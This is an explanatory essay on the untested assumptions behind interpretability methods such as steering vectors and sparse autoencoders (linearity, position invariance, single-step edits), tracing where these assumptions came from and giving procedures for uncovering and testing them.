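# Finding and testing the tacit assumptions that interpretability researchers share

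## What interpretability methods do and what they take for granted

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems. Developers design a training process rather than writing a network's capabilities by hand, and the network acquires those capabilities from data, usually without anyone knowing how, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field. They set a practical standard, under which a person understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other goal, such as controlling it more closely.

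Interpretability researchers take two approaches. In reverse engineering, they split the network into components and ask what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for the components that correspond to it. Both approaches require assumptions about how a network stores information, because the raw numbers come without labels. One common assumption is that each concept is represented as a direction in a space of many dimensions. Another is that the same description holds at every word of a text. Much of the field's evidence depends on such assumptions, and researchers have tested some of them far better than others.

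### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer does two things. An attention block carries information between positions, so that the vector at position i can take in material from positions up to i. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the vector already there, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. With h(l, i) for the vector at position i after layer l, and leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

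h(l, i) = h(l − 1, i) + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector h(l, i) is called an activation, and the running sum the layers build up is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because layers add to the stream, anything a researcher adds at one layer passes on to all the later ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) says this is what makes steering possible. The later layers contain non-linear operations, though, so doubling the amount added need not double the effect on the text.

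### Probes, patching, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from activations alone. To look for sentiment, researchers run the model on positive and negative sentences, store the activations from one layer, train the probe on most of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe separates the two groups with a flat boundary, and researchers treat the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the sentiment direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that the model may not use it.

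Activation patching comes closer to showing what causes a model's output. The researcher runs the model on a source text, such as "Paris is in", and stores one activation. The researcher then runs the model on a target text, such as "Rome is in", swaps in the stored activation partway through, and lets the run finish. If the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France", the patched part carried information that matters for the answer. The replacement can also be zero, random noise or an average over many inputs, though zeros and noise may put the network into states it never reaches in normal use. A finer version replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen linear subspace, which assumes that the feature of interest occupies a linear subspace.

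A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that breaks an activation into parts a person might be able to name. It rewrites an activation h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a fixed offset, the d's are learned directions (the dictionary) and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. The dictionary has more directions than h has dimensions, but training pushes most of the f's to zero on any given input. It does so by minimising the squared distance between h and its reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's. Behind the design lies the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which can work if only a few are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues find a further assumption implicit in the penalty, namely that a sparser decomposition is easier to interpret than a denser one.

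A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained one by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs of prompts and averaged the differences to reduce noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but the first ends with the letter of the answer that displays a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the second ends with the letter of the opposite answer. For each pair, they subtracted the activation at the second prompt's answer letter from the activation at the first's. The two prompts differ only in that letter, so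 the subtraction should cancel everything unrelated to the behaviour.

### One formula, three assumptions

To steer the model, the researcher picks a layer l and a strength α and makes this edit as the model runs:

h(l, i) → h(l, i) + αv, with the same v and α at every position i

The formula hardly changes from paper to paper. *Angular Steering* (2025) writes it with a unit-length direction instead of v and without a position index. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which covers a different family of generative models, states that the addition applies to every token. The range of i does vary between papers. Panickssery and colleagues edit all positions after the user's prompt, Turner and colleagues edit only a subset, and *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) edits only the final token.

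The linearity assumption is in the term αv, which represents the concept as a direction and its amount as a multiple of that direction. Sharkey and colleagues split the underlying hypothesis into two claims: concepts combine by adding their vectors, and a vector's scale represents the intensity of its concept. The edit relies on both claims. It adds the same vector whatever the stream already contains, whether the text is a question about tax or a love poem. This is right only if the concept lies in the same direction from every starting point.

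Position invariance is harder to see because its only sign is a missing subscript i on v and α. The same vector is added at the same strength to the first word of an answer, a comma and the last word. Panickssery and colleagues measure v at one kind of position, the answer letter of a multiple-choice question, and then apply it throughout free text. Linearity alone doesn't justify this, because a concept could be a direction at every position and still require a different amount, or a different direction, at each.

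The single step sits in the arrow. The edit takes the activation from start to finish in one jump, and nothing recomputes v on the way. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, write down a more general edit in which the activation travels by N small moves:

h(next) = h(now) + (T/N) · u(h(now), t, c)

Here c is the concept, T sets the total strength, t tracks progress along the path, and u is a learned rule that gives the next direction from the activation's current position. If u always returns the same vector v, and T equals α, the N steps add up to αv, as in the standard formula, so a single step gives the same result as many. The number of steps matters only where the best direction changes along the way, which ties the single-step assumption closely to linearity. Jin and colleagues, who challenge all three assumptions, describe them as simplifications built into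 most steering methods without rigorous validation.

### Tacit assumptions, open simplifications and idealisations

A tacit assumption is a condition that an inference needs but that its authors neither state nor test. Whether a method involves tacit assumptions therefore depends on what researchers conclude from it. If a team reports only that adding αv made a model more sycophantic on the team's test questions, that result holds whether or not the model represents concepts linearly. If the team also concludes that v is how the model represents sycophancy, that conclusion relies on the representation being linear and on v having the same meaning at every position.

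Causal claims rest on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out one causal explanation. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should disclose these assumptions but usually leave them implicit and offer a validation score instead, such as a measure of how faithfully a proposed mechanism reproduces the model's behaviour. A validation score cannot replace the assumptions because two incompatible mechanisms can both score well.

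An openly stated simplification may be as untested as a tacit one, but readers know it is there. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering deserves a place beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models. They write in their limitations section that linear structure is a modelling assumption and may not hold uniformly across tasks, layers or models. They add that they need only approximate linearity, stable and widespread enough for interventions to work in practice. A critic can start from that stated requirement. The same assumption can be stated in one paper and tacit in the next, so an auditor has to check for it paper by paper.

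Idealisations are different again, because their users know they are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* defines idealised models as ones that deliberately simplify or distort something complicated to make it tractable. A physicist who treats an ice rink as frictionless knows that the ice has a little friction, and can add it back to work out how much leaving it out changed the answer. Philosophers call this a Galilean idealisation, and some restrict the name to distortions that one can remove step by step. On one account, such models teach us about real systems only if a system's behaviour gets closer to the ideal case as its properties do. That condition fails for some systems, so it needs checking too.

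Position invariance could be justified as an approximation if someone measured how much the right edit varies from token to token and showed that a uniform edit loses little. Nobody has measured that error, so calling position invariance an approximation only expresses a hope that the error is small.

### Why replication does not expose a shared assumption

A second laboratory that repeats a study can find a coding error, a lucky sample or an effect peculiar to one model, but it will not find an assumption it copies along with the rest of the method. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) make this point formally in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*. They define a study to include the assumed model of the data, the method of analysis and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Replications are independent only given those shared elements, and how often a result reproduces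 depends on them as well as on the truth.

They illustrate this with simulated data in which the true slope of a line is 20. An analysis that mishandles measurement error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.94 to 12.37, while the correct model gives 19.86 to 20.21. The wrong analysis produces about the same wrong slope on each new sample, and at some levels of measurement error the false result reproduces almost every time. Larger samples do not help, because they only narrow the interval around the wrong slope.

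Suppose twenty laboratories each compute a steering vector at the answer letter, add it at every later position and find that the behaviour increases. All twenty kept the edit constant across positions, so none has data on what a varying edit would have done. Their results would look the same if position invariance were true, or if it were false and one average edit worked passably well. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several incompatible explanations. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* uses a mathematical model of a scientific community to reach a similar conclusion, that many confirmations are not enough to ensure convergence on the truth.

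Testing a result with a different method is a better check than repeating the same one. *Perspectives on scientific error* recommends triangulation, which means studying one question with several methods that have different weaknesses. *Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that methods may agree because they share a bias. Linear probes, SAEs and steering vectors share such a bias, since all three can only produce directions. Each could still have failed, so their successes support the weak form of the linearity assumption, that models encode some concepts linearly. Because of the shared bias, they give little support to the strong form, that models encode all concepts this way.

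The philosopher Helen Longino argues that data bear on a hypothesis only through background assumptions, and that the chain of justification eventually reaches assumptions for which no evidence is available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her account in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), the only check on these assumptions is criticism, from inside the community or from another one. When every member shares an assumption, criticism from inside is unlikely to arise unprompted, so someone has to seek it out.

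Researchers have to notice an assumption before they can test it. In the steering formula, that means noticing that v lacks a subscript. The test must then give the assumption a chance to fail, for instance by letting v differ between positions while the rest of the method stays fixed. The result is seldom easy to interpret, because a freer edit that works better may do so because of its extra parameters. If the assumption fails, researchers can nearly always replace it with another, but the new one deserves more trust than the old only if it predicts something they did not already know and that later turns out to be true.

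## How an untested assumption comes to be shared

Researchers usually adopt an assumption along with something they want to use, such as an equation, a test set or a piece of code, rather than by explicit agreement. Linearity is the best-documented example in interpretability because the main steps in its spread were published, from a 1990 theory of how neural networks could store symbols to the sparse autoencoders of 2023. Some of those steps added evidence, while others only reused an equation.

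### Vector addition before deep learning

Interpretability took most of its ideas from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older programme that modelled the mind with simple neural networks. Lee Sharkey, lead author on the *Open Problems* review, argues this in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). He traces the idea that representations add together linearly to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, and the method behind SAEs to the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field.

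Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, wanted networks to hold structured objects such as strings and sentence trees. He split a string into roles (first place, second place) and fillers (the letters in those places) and gave each one a vector. To bind a letter to its place, he multiplied every number in one vector by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product (⊗). To get the whole string, he added the results:

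aba → a⊗r₁ + b⊗r₂ + a⊗r₃

Smolensky writes that connectionists had traditionally represented "A and B" by adding the pattern for A to the pattern for B, and he adopted the practice. He noted that addition is suitable because, like "and", it does not depend on order or grouping. But logical OR, which several existing models applied to units that are either on or off, has the same property. He began with ordinary numbers because their mathematics is, on the whole, simpler.

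He also acknowledged that under this scheme some sets of strings, such as ax, bx, ay and by, cannot have linearly independent patterns. Adding the patterns for ax and by gives the same vector as adding those for bx and ay, so when a network holds either pair at once, its state doesn't show which letters went together.

Smolensky designed a scheme for combining representations by addition and proved what it could store and recover. He did not claim that trained networks arrive at this scheme by themselves, and he thought the learning methods of the day were too weak to learn linguistic representations at all. His paper shows that the scheme can work, but it does not show that language models use it.

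Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why cells in an early stage of the visual cortex respond to small edges at particular angles. They started from what they called a "basic assumption", that an image is a weighted sum of basic patterns:

I(x, y) = a₁φ₁(x, y) + a₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Olshausen and Field's algorithm learned patterns φ that reproduced small patches of nature photographs while keeping most of the weights a near zero. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of its 192 patterns were small, localised and similar to the edges that the cells prefer. This is good evidence that sparseness can account for the cells' behaviour if the code is linear, but the experiment did not test whether it is. They also checked the algorithm on three artificial sets of images, but they had built all three by adding components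 together, so the checks showed only that the algorithm finds the components when an image is a sum of them. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they moved on to codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions, which SAEs also use.

An SAE uses almost the same equation, but with an activation in place of the image, which changes the claim. In 1996, Olshausen and Field modeled the image that reaches the eye as a sum. They described responses in later stages of the visual pathway as highly nonlinear and left those stages as an open challenge. Their results have no bearing on whether activations deep inside a language model are sums of meaningful parts.

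Inheritance does not explain everything, though. Sharkey's post points out that neuroscientists had reported neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998, yet interpretability researchers at first studied neurons one at a time and had to rediscover the problem. They adopted only some of neuroscience's ideas, and they probably chose the linear sum partly because it is easy to fit and take apart afterwards.

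### Word arithmetic and a forgiving test

The best-known evidence for linearity came from word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a network to predict words and examined the vector it had learned for each one. The step from "apple" to "apples" turned out to be close to the step from "car" to "cars". To measure how general this was, they wrote analogy questions and answered them by arithmetic. For "see is to saw as return is to what?", they computed

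y = vector(saw) − vector(see) + vector(return)

and chose the word whose vector made the smallest angle with y. They stated the assumption outright: all pairs of words that share a relation differ by the same constant offset. Their best vectors answered 39.6 per cent of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, where guessing would have managed a small fraction of one per cent. Vectors from an older technique, latent semantic analysis, never got above 16.5 per cent. So this was real evidence, from a test that some vectors did badly on.

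In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) credit cognitive scientists with first proposing that analogies form parallelograms. They found that this model fits some relations between words better than others.

In 2013, the year of the first analogy test, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues made analogy accuracy a design goal in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. They released a test of 19,544 questions and tried to build models that preserve linear regularities among words. They also dropped the non-linear hidden layer to save computation. Anyone who later found linear structure in these vectors, known as word2vec, was partly finding what the designers had selected for.

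That paper mentions in parentheses that the search for the nearest word excludes the words in the question. The exclusion became standard practice. When Linzen (2016) removed this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was one of the question's own words 98 per cent of the time. It was usually the starting word ("return" in the example above), which means that adding the offset had not moved the vector far enough for another word to be nearest.

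With the rule on, the method can pick the right answer just because it is the starting word's nearest neighbour. Linzen measured this by ignoring the offset and always answering with the nearest neighbour. On plurals, this was right 70 per cent of the time. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it scored 45 per cent.

The offsets do carry information. In one of the three sets of vectors Linzen tested, the full method scored 60 per cent overall, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour shortcut. But a consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, and accuracy on common capitals fell from 90 to 53 per cent when he reversed the questions. Readers could not tell from the headline accuracy alone whether it came from consistent offsets or close neighbours. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, rejected the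 offset both as a model of linguistic relations and as a benchmark.

### From toy models to sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea that networks represent features linearly into modern interpretability, and argued for it. The paper called the idea a hypothesis and said it was not trivial. It cited word vectors, interpretable neurons and the fact that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, and added an intuition that non-linear representations would generally be inefficient. But it dropped a qualification from 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig wrote that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands very close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* writes this with an equals sign.

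Their experiment used small networks that squeeze a list x of made-up features into a shorter vector h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When many features were active at once, the network represented only the most important ones, as many as h has dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, it also represented extra features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The experiment could have found no superposition, and it found none when Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU. It could not test linearity in the same way, because W is a matrix and gives every feature a direction by construction. They wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

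The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "exemplar" for a solved problem that a scientific community uses as a model for solving others. On his account, physics students learn Newton's second law less from its statement than from working through problems about pendulums and inclined planes, until they can recognize a new problem as one of the same kind. They also absorb things that no textbook states, including which simplifications are acceptable. People who learn from an exemplar adopt its set-up along with its result, often without evaluating the set-up separately.

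*Toy Models* worked this way for SAEs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a follow-up with several of the same authors, took up its problem of recovering features from superposition. It chose an SAE over other dictionary learning methods because an SAE can handle very large datasets and because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. It relied on earlier findings for the claim that features are represented linearly, with a "but see" beside the word-vector work. It introduced its criteria for a good decomposition with the words "Suppose that a dictionary exists".

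Bricken and colleagues then trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. The typical direction had a meaning people could recognise, and together the directions accounted for a non-trivial part of what the layer does. This supports the weak form of the linearity assumption, that some concepts are directions, but not the strong form. They looked for a simple measure of success but found no satisfactory one, which made a poor fit harder to notice.

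A shared assumption also affects what researchers count as a problem. When they enlarge an SAE's dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and many treat this as a defect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a defect only if a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules without asking which description is true. If networks are like organisms in this respect, a coarse dictionary and a fine one may both be right, for different purposes.

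### How one constant vector became the default in steering

Steering has a second origin, in image generation. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to early generative models whose users could change a facial expression by adding a direction v to the model's internal code z. That code was a single vector for the whole image, so users did not have to choose a position at which to add v. A language model has an activation for every token, so applying the same method there also requires position invariance.

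Turner and colleagues edited a subset of positions, while Panickssery and colleagues edited the whole answer. The second group had no new evidence about position, because averaging over more prompts doesn't test other places in the text. They showed that the wider edit changed behaviour, and carried over the idea that one vector would work at every position.

The constant vector then became a regular baseline in benchmarks. AxBench tests steering on thousands of concepts and scores the results from 0 to 2. One of its baselines is DiffMean, a difference between average activations, which Jin and colleagues put in the same class as Panickssery's method. On the smaller of two models, DiffMean scored 0.178, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.731. The gap showed that something was wrong, but the low score could have come from the fixed direction, the uniform strength, the single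 step or a poor estimate of the vector, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) requires a constant steering vector. Each method supplies one vector, and the benchmark adds it at a fixed layer and varies only the strength. This common interface makes methods easier to compare, but a method whose vector changes from token to token can't be tested in its original form, so no result from the benchmark could show that such changes help. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses constant steering as a baseline, so its results could show that another method works better.

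Researchers also inherit smaller choices from benchmarks. Both *Steer Like the LLM* and Jin and colleagues report AxBench results at layer 20. When Jin and colleagues moved their own method to layer 10, its score went from 1.015 to 1.044, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. That result gives no reason to prefer layer 20, but using it lets researchers compare their scores with published ones.

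### Why few people go back and check

Incentives are an obvious possible explanation, but the evidence about them is thin. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, a blog post by elsiejang1, asserts that AI researchers have strong incentives to pursue capability gains over foundational questions, but offers no data on this. The post reports that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from about 3,300 in 2017 to over 21,000 in 2025, and that in a 2021 experiment a second committee rejected more than half of the papers recommended for spotlight presentations. Those figures suggest that reviewing is overstretched and inconsistent, not that reviewers undervalue tests of foundations.

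An assumption may come to be shared without being tested because of what the field accepts as a contribution. According to Sharkey's post, interpretability adopted from neuroscience the standard that showing a neuron is involved in some interesting representation is a legitimate result, and later work applied that standard to SAE directions. A researcher can meet it by assuming linearity and finding a meaningful direction, whereas one who tests linearity and finds that it holds has spent months confirming what colleagues already believed.

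Publishing a criticism may not be enough either. Helen Longino holds that only criticism can check background assumptions. Her example is chipped stones from early human sites, which are evidence of men hunting under one assumption about who made tools and why, and of women gathering and preparing plants under another. For criticism to work, she argues, a community needs public venues for it, shared standards, roughly equal intellectual authority among members, and uptake, meaning that members change their beliefs in response.

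Linzen was able to publish, and he recommended that future studies report the nearest-neighbour baseline. It is harder to find signs that later papers took this up. Bricken and colleagues use "but see" to acknowledge that the word-vector story is disputed, while the equals sign in *Toy Models* doesn't indicate any dispute.

Models of scientific communities suggest another mechanism, which operates even when everyone's motives are good. In a 2007 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists repeatedly choose between a familiar method and a new one that is in fact slightly better, and they learn from their own results and their neighbours'. If the first trials of the better method go badly and everyone hears about it, everyone drops it, and no new results correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections are slower to settle on a method but more often right, because somebody keeps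 trying the new one. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that this effect holds only in a narrow range of conditions, where the problem is hard. The model fits cases where people tried an alternative and abandoned it too early. It fits position-varying steering less well, because the first steering papers did not compare edits that vary by position with a constant edit.

### Telling good evidence from copying

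Researchers also come to share an assumption because the evidence for it is good. To tell this apart from agreement on an untested assumption, it helps to ask whether the results that persuaded them could have come out differently. The linear map in *Toy Models* could not have, but some of the word-vector results could, and the offset method beat Linzen's shortcuts even after he had exposed the flaw in the test.

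Researchers' reactions to counterexamples also help show whether they have good reason to share an assumption. Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and found that it seemed not to store the state of the board as directions. Nanda and colleagues then found directions by describing each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Bricken and colleagues single out this exchange as exciting, and it is a fair example of justified convergence because Nanda and colleagues answered a published challenge with a result that others could check.

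The exchange also shows how researchers could defend the linearity assumption too easily. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. If researchers may redefine the features after every failed test, no result can count against linearity. The new description therefore needs independent evidence, such as correct predictions of which moves the network will make after someone edits the "mine" direction.

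The 2013 evidence for linearity concerned single words and a limited set of relations, and the results varied a great deal from one relation to the next. Researchers now also assume linearity for traits such as sycophancy in long passages of text. They had decent evidence for a limited claim and often worked as if they had it for a general one. Position invariance has weaker support, because the steps from "Love" minus "Hate" to the benchmarks supplied no evidence for it.

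Jin and colleagues' comparison of eleven earlier steering methods suggests that this difference matters in practice. In nine, the edit depends on the current activation instead of being a fixed vector. Only four take more than one step, and only four use context from other positions. Convenience may explain part of the gap, since an edit that depends on the activation is fairly simple to build and already varies somewhat between tokens. But by then linearity had also been named, written about and publicly criticized, and the other two assumptions mostly had not.

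## Finding the assumptions in a method

The assumption of position invariance spread through steering research without a name, so nobody could have found it by searching the literature. A researcher can still find such assumptions by starting from a formula, a training loss, an architecture, a set of rival methods or a conclusion in the papers. Each needs its own procedure, and the procedures tend to fail in different ways.

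### Write the method as a special case

A researcher can find a method's assumptions by letting the fixed parts of its formula vary. The assumptions are the restrictions that bring the original formula back.

Jin and colleagues do this for steering. In the continuous version of their general edit, the activation h moves along a path, and a rule v gives its velocity at each moment:

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

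Here c, t and T mean the same as in the step-by-step version, and v is the rule written there as u, not a fixed steering vector. The steered activation is the starting point plus everything the rule adds on the way:

h(T) = h(0) + ∫₀ᵀ v(h(t), t, c) dt

Now suppose v ignores both h and t, so that it returns one vector δ(c) for each concept. The integral of a constant over a time T is T times the constant:

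h(T) = h(0) + Tδ(c)

With T = α, this is the standard edit, h + αδ(c).

If we lift only one of the two restrictions and let v depend on t but not on h, the path may bend, but every activation is still shifted by the same total vector, which could be added in one step. So for a given T, taking several steps matters only if v depends on h. Suppose a concept is fully present when one coordinate of the activation equals 10, and v pushes that coordinate towards 10 and shrinks to zero there. An activation that starts at 2 moves up by nearly 8, and one that starts at 9 moves up by nearly 1. Adding 8 to both would take the first to 10 but the second to 17.

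The standard edit has a third restriction, position invariance, which means that every row of δ(c) is the same. Jin and colleagues' h holds the activations for the whole text, one row per token, so a rule that ignores h and t could still return a different row for each token. Someone who wrote the general equation for a single token and reused it at every token would have built position invariance into the general version too, without noticing.

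That is how this procedure usually fails: a general formula reveals only the restrictions that it lifts. Jin and colleagues' flow runs at one layer and changes activations, not weights, so it gives no reason to question either choice. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, depart from both. They adapt the matrices that the attention blocks use, at every layer, and describe the resulting shift as

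α(x, c) · d(x, c)

This is a strength times a direction, and both can depend on the input text x. It reduces to a constant vector only if neither the strength nor the direction depends on the text. These are two assumptions, and one could be true without the other. The flow equation does not show them separately, so it is worth generalising a method in more than one way.

### Read the training loss as a prior

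Many training losses add a penalty to a measure of misfit. Bayesian statistics offers a way to translate the penalty into an assumption about the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the explanation, times the explanation's prior probability (how likely it was before anyone saw the data). Taking logarithms and reversing the signs turns the product into a sum:

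−log P(explanation | data) = −log P(data | explanation) − log P(explanation) + constant

If the misfit corresponds to the first term on the right, the penalty corresponds to the second. Minimising the loss then finds the most probable explanation under a prior proportional to e^(−penalty). The procedure is to write out that prior and check whether the data look like it.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, did this for SAEs. Write f(i) for the list of feature strengths at position i, and |f(i)| for their sum. Over a text of n tokens, the penalty is

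λ|f(1)| + λ|f(2)| + … + λ|f(n)|

and the implied prior is

P(f(1), …, f(n)) ∝ e^(−λ|f(1)|) × e^(−λ|f(2)|) × … × e^(−λ|f(n)|)

The sum in the exponent has become a product with one factor per position, so the positions are independent. The factors all have the same form, so every position also has the same distribution. Under this prior, a "tax" feature that is active at token 40 is no more likely to be active at token 41, and a model should need no more features late in a text than early on.

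Lubana and colleagues checked these implications on activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which activations at that position vary from text to text. It rose steadily through the text, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They then measured how much of an activation's variance they could explain by combining the activations before it, and found that 500 tokens of context explained up to 80 per cent.

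Both measurements have limits. The dimension estimate assumes that activations are sums of nearly perpendicular dictionary directions, so this test of one SAE assumption depends on another. Also, even random vectors would capture some of the signal. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of an evenly spread signal, though that is still far below 80 per cent.

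An example shows why a rising dimension could matter. Suppose an SAE must use exactly 20 directions at every token, while the model represents 4 features at token 10 and 36 at token 500. Twenty is the right average but the wrong number at both tokens. At token 10, the SAE uses 16 directions that the activation doesn't need, so a reader sees features that aren't there. At token 500, the SAE leaves out 16 features. If all 36 are perpendicular and equally strong, it loses 16/36, or 44 per cent, of the activation's squared length.

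Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE with too small a budget can keep its error low only by assigning different features to some nearly identical activations. If the activations around some point vary in three independent ways, no fixed pair of directions can reproduce them all, so an SAE limited to two directions has to switch between pairs. They suggest that this may explain why SAE features split as dictionaries grow.

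Not every SAE uses a fixed number of directions at each token. TopK does, keeping the k strongest, so the problem applies to it in full. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so in the example above it could use 4 directions at one token and 36 at the other. An SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty can also use more directions when the activation requires them. Lubana and colleagues derive an independent prior for all of these designs, though the designs behave differently in practice.

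A dispute in cosmology shows how easy it is to read too much into a prior. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (Starck, Donoho and colleagues, 2013) defends using the same kind of penalty to fill gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Critics had read the penalty as a belief that the map's coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, and objected that they are Gaussian under standard theory. Starck and colleagues reply that estimates need not follow the prior and that a wrong prior can still give the right answer. For example, under suitable conditions the penalty exactly recovers signals that are mostly zeros, even though a Laplace distribution almost never produces an exact zero.

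Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, prove that long lists of numbers drawn from a Laplace distribution are not even approximately sparse. Anyone who read the L1 penalty as a belief that features follow this distribution would have to conclude that SAE researchers expect features not to be sparse. But according to *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018), researchers choose this penalty mainly because it gives solutions with many zeros.

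An independent prior does not force an SAE's features to be independent, because each activation already carries information from earlier tokens that the SAE can pick up. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after a feature of a standard SAE becomes active, later activations stay aligned with its direction. The alignment lasts longer in real documents than in strings of sentences from different documents.

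They also found evidence that encoding each token separately loses information. Features active at earlier tokens helped correct the SAE's errors at later ones, but this improvement vanished when the earlier features came from the mixed-up documents. If the SAE had captured everything at each token, there would have been nothing left to correct. The procedure needs follow-up tests like this one because the prior only suggests where a method might go wrong.

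Researchers can look for assumptions in the loss functions of proposed fixes in the same way. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets aside a group of high-level features and adds a loss term that is lower when those features stay similar from one token to the next. This adds the assumption that the designer can decide in advance how many features should persist, and Luo and colleagues object to the method for that reason.

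### Work out what the encoder can separate

An architecture can also carry assumptions that don't appear in the loss. In an SAE, a researcher can look for them in the encoder, which determines which features are active. The first step is to describe the shape of the region of activations that turn a given feature on. The next is to ask what shape a concept would need for one feature to be active on all its instances and nothing else.

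Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, call the match between encoder and concept a duality, because each can be worked out from the other. In the most common design, a feature's strength is

f = ReLU(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights and b a fixed number. The feature is active when w · h is greater than −b, which is true of everything on one side of a flat boundary. A ReLU feature can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Hindupur and colleagues make the same analysis for two other designs:

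| Encoder | A feature is active when | What a concept must be like for one feature to match it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its weighted sum is above zero | a flat boundary separates it from other concepts |
| JumpReLU | its weighted sum is above a learned threshold | a flat boundary separates it from other concepts |
| TopK | its weighted sum is among the k largest | it differs from other concepts in angle, and all concepts need the same number of dimensions |

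This assumption is distinct from linearity. Suppose a model represents size along a single direction, with small objects at 1, medium ones at 2 and large ones at 3. The representation is linear, but no single threshold separates the medium objects from the others. Hindupur and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the usual motivation for ReLU SAEs, which is that they follow from linear representation.

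They tested the deductions on artificial data in which clusters of points stood for concepts. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters where no flat boundary could isolate them. They scored features by F1, which combines how many of a concept's instances a feature catches with how often it is right when it activates. A perfect match scores 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but never above 0.5 on one that it couldn't, however many features the SAE could use at once.

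To test TopK SAEs, Hindupur and colleagues built five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension, so no small value of k worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active features and worked for nearly every cluster. Concepts in language models probably vary in dimension too. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some models represent truth along one dimension and the days of the week as a circle in two.

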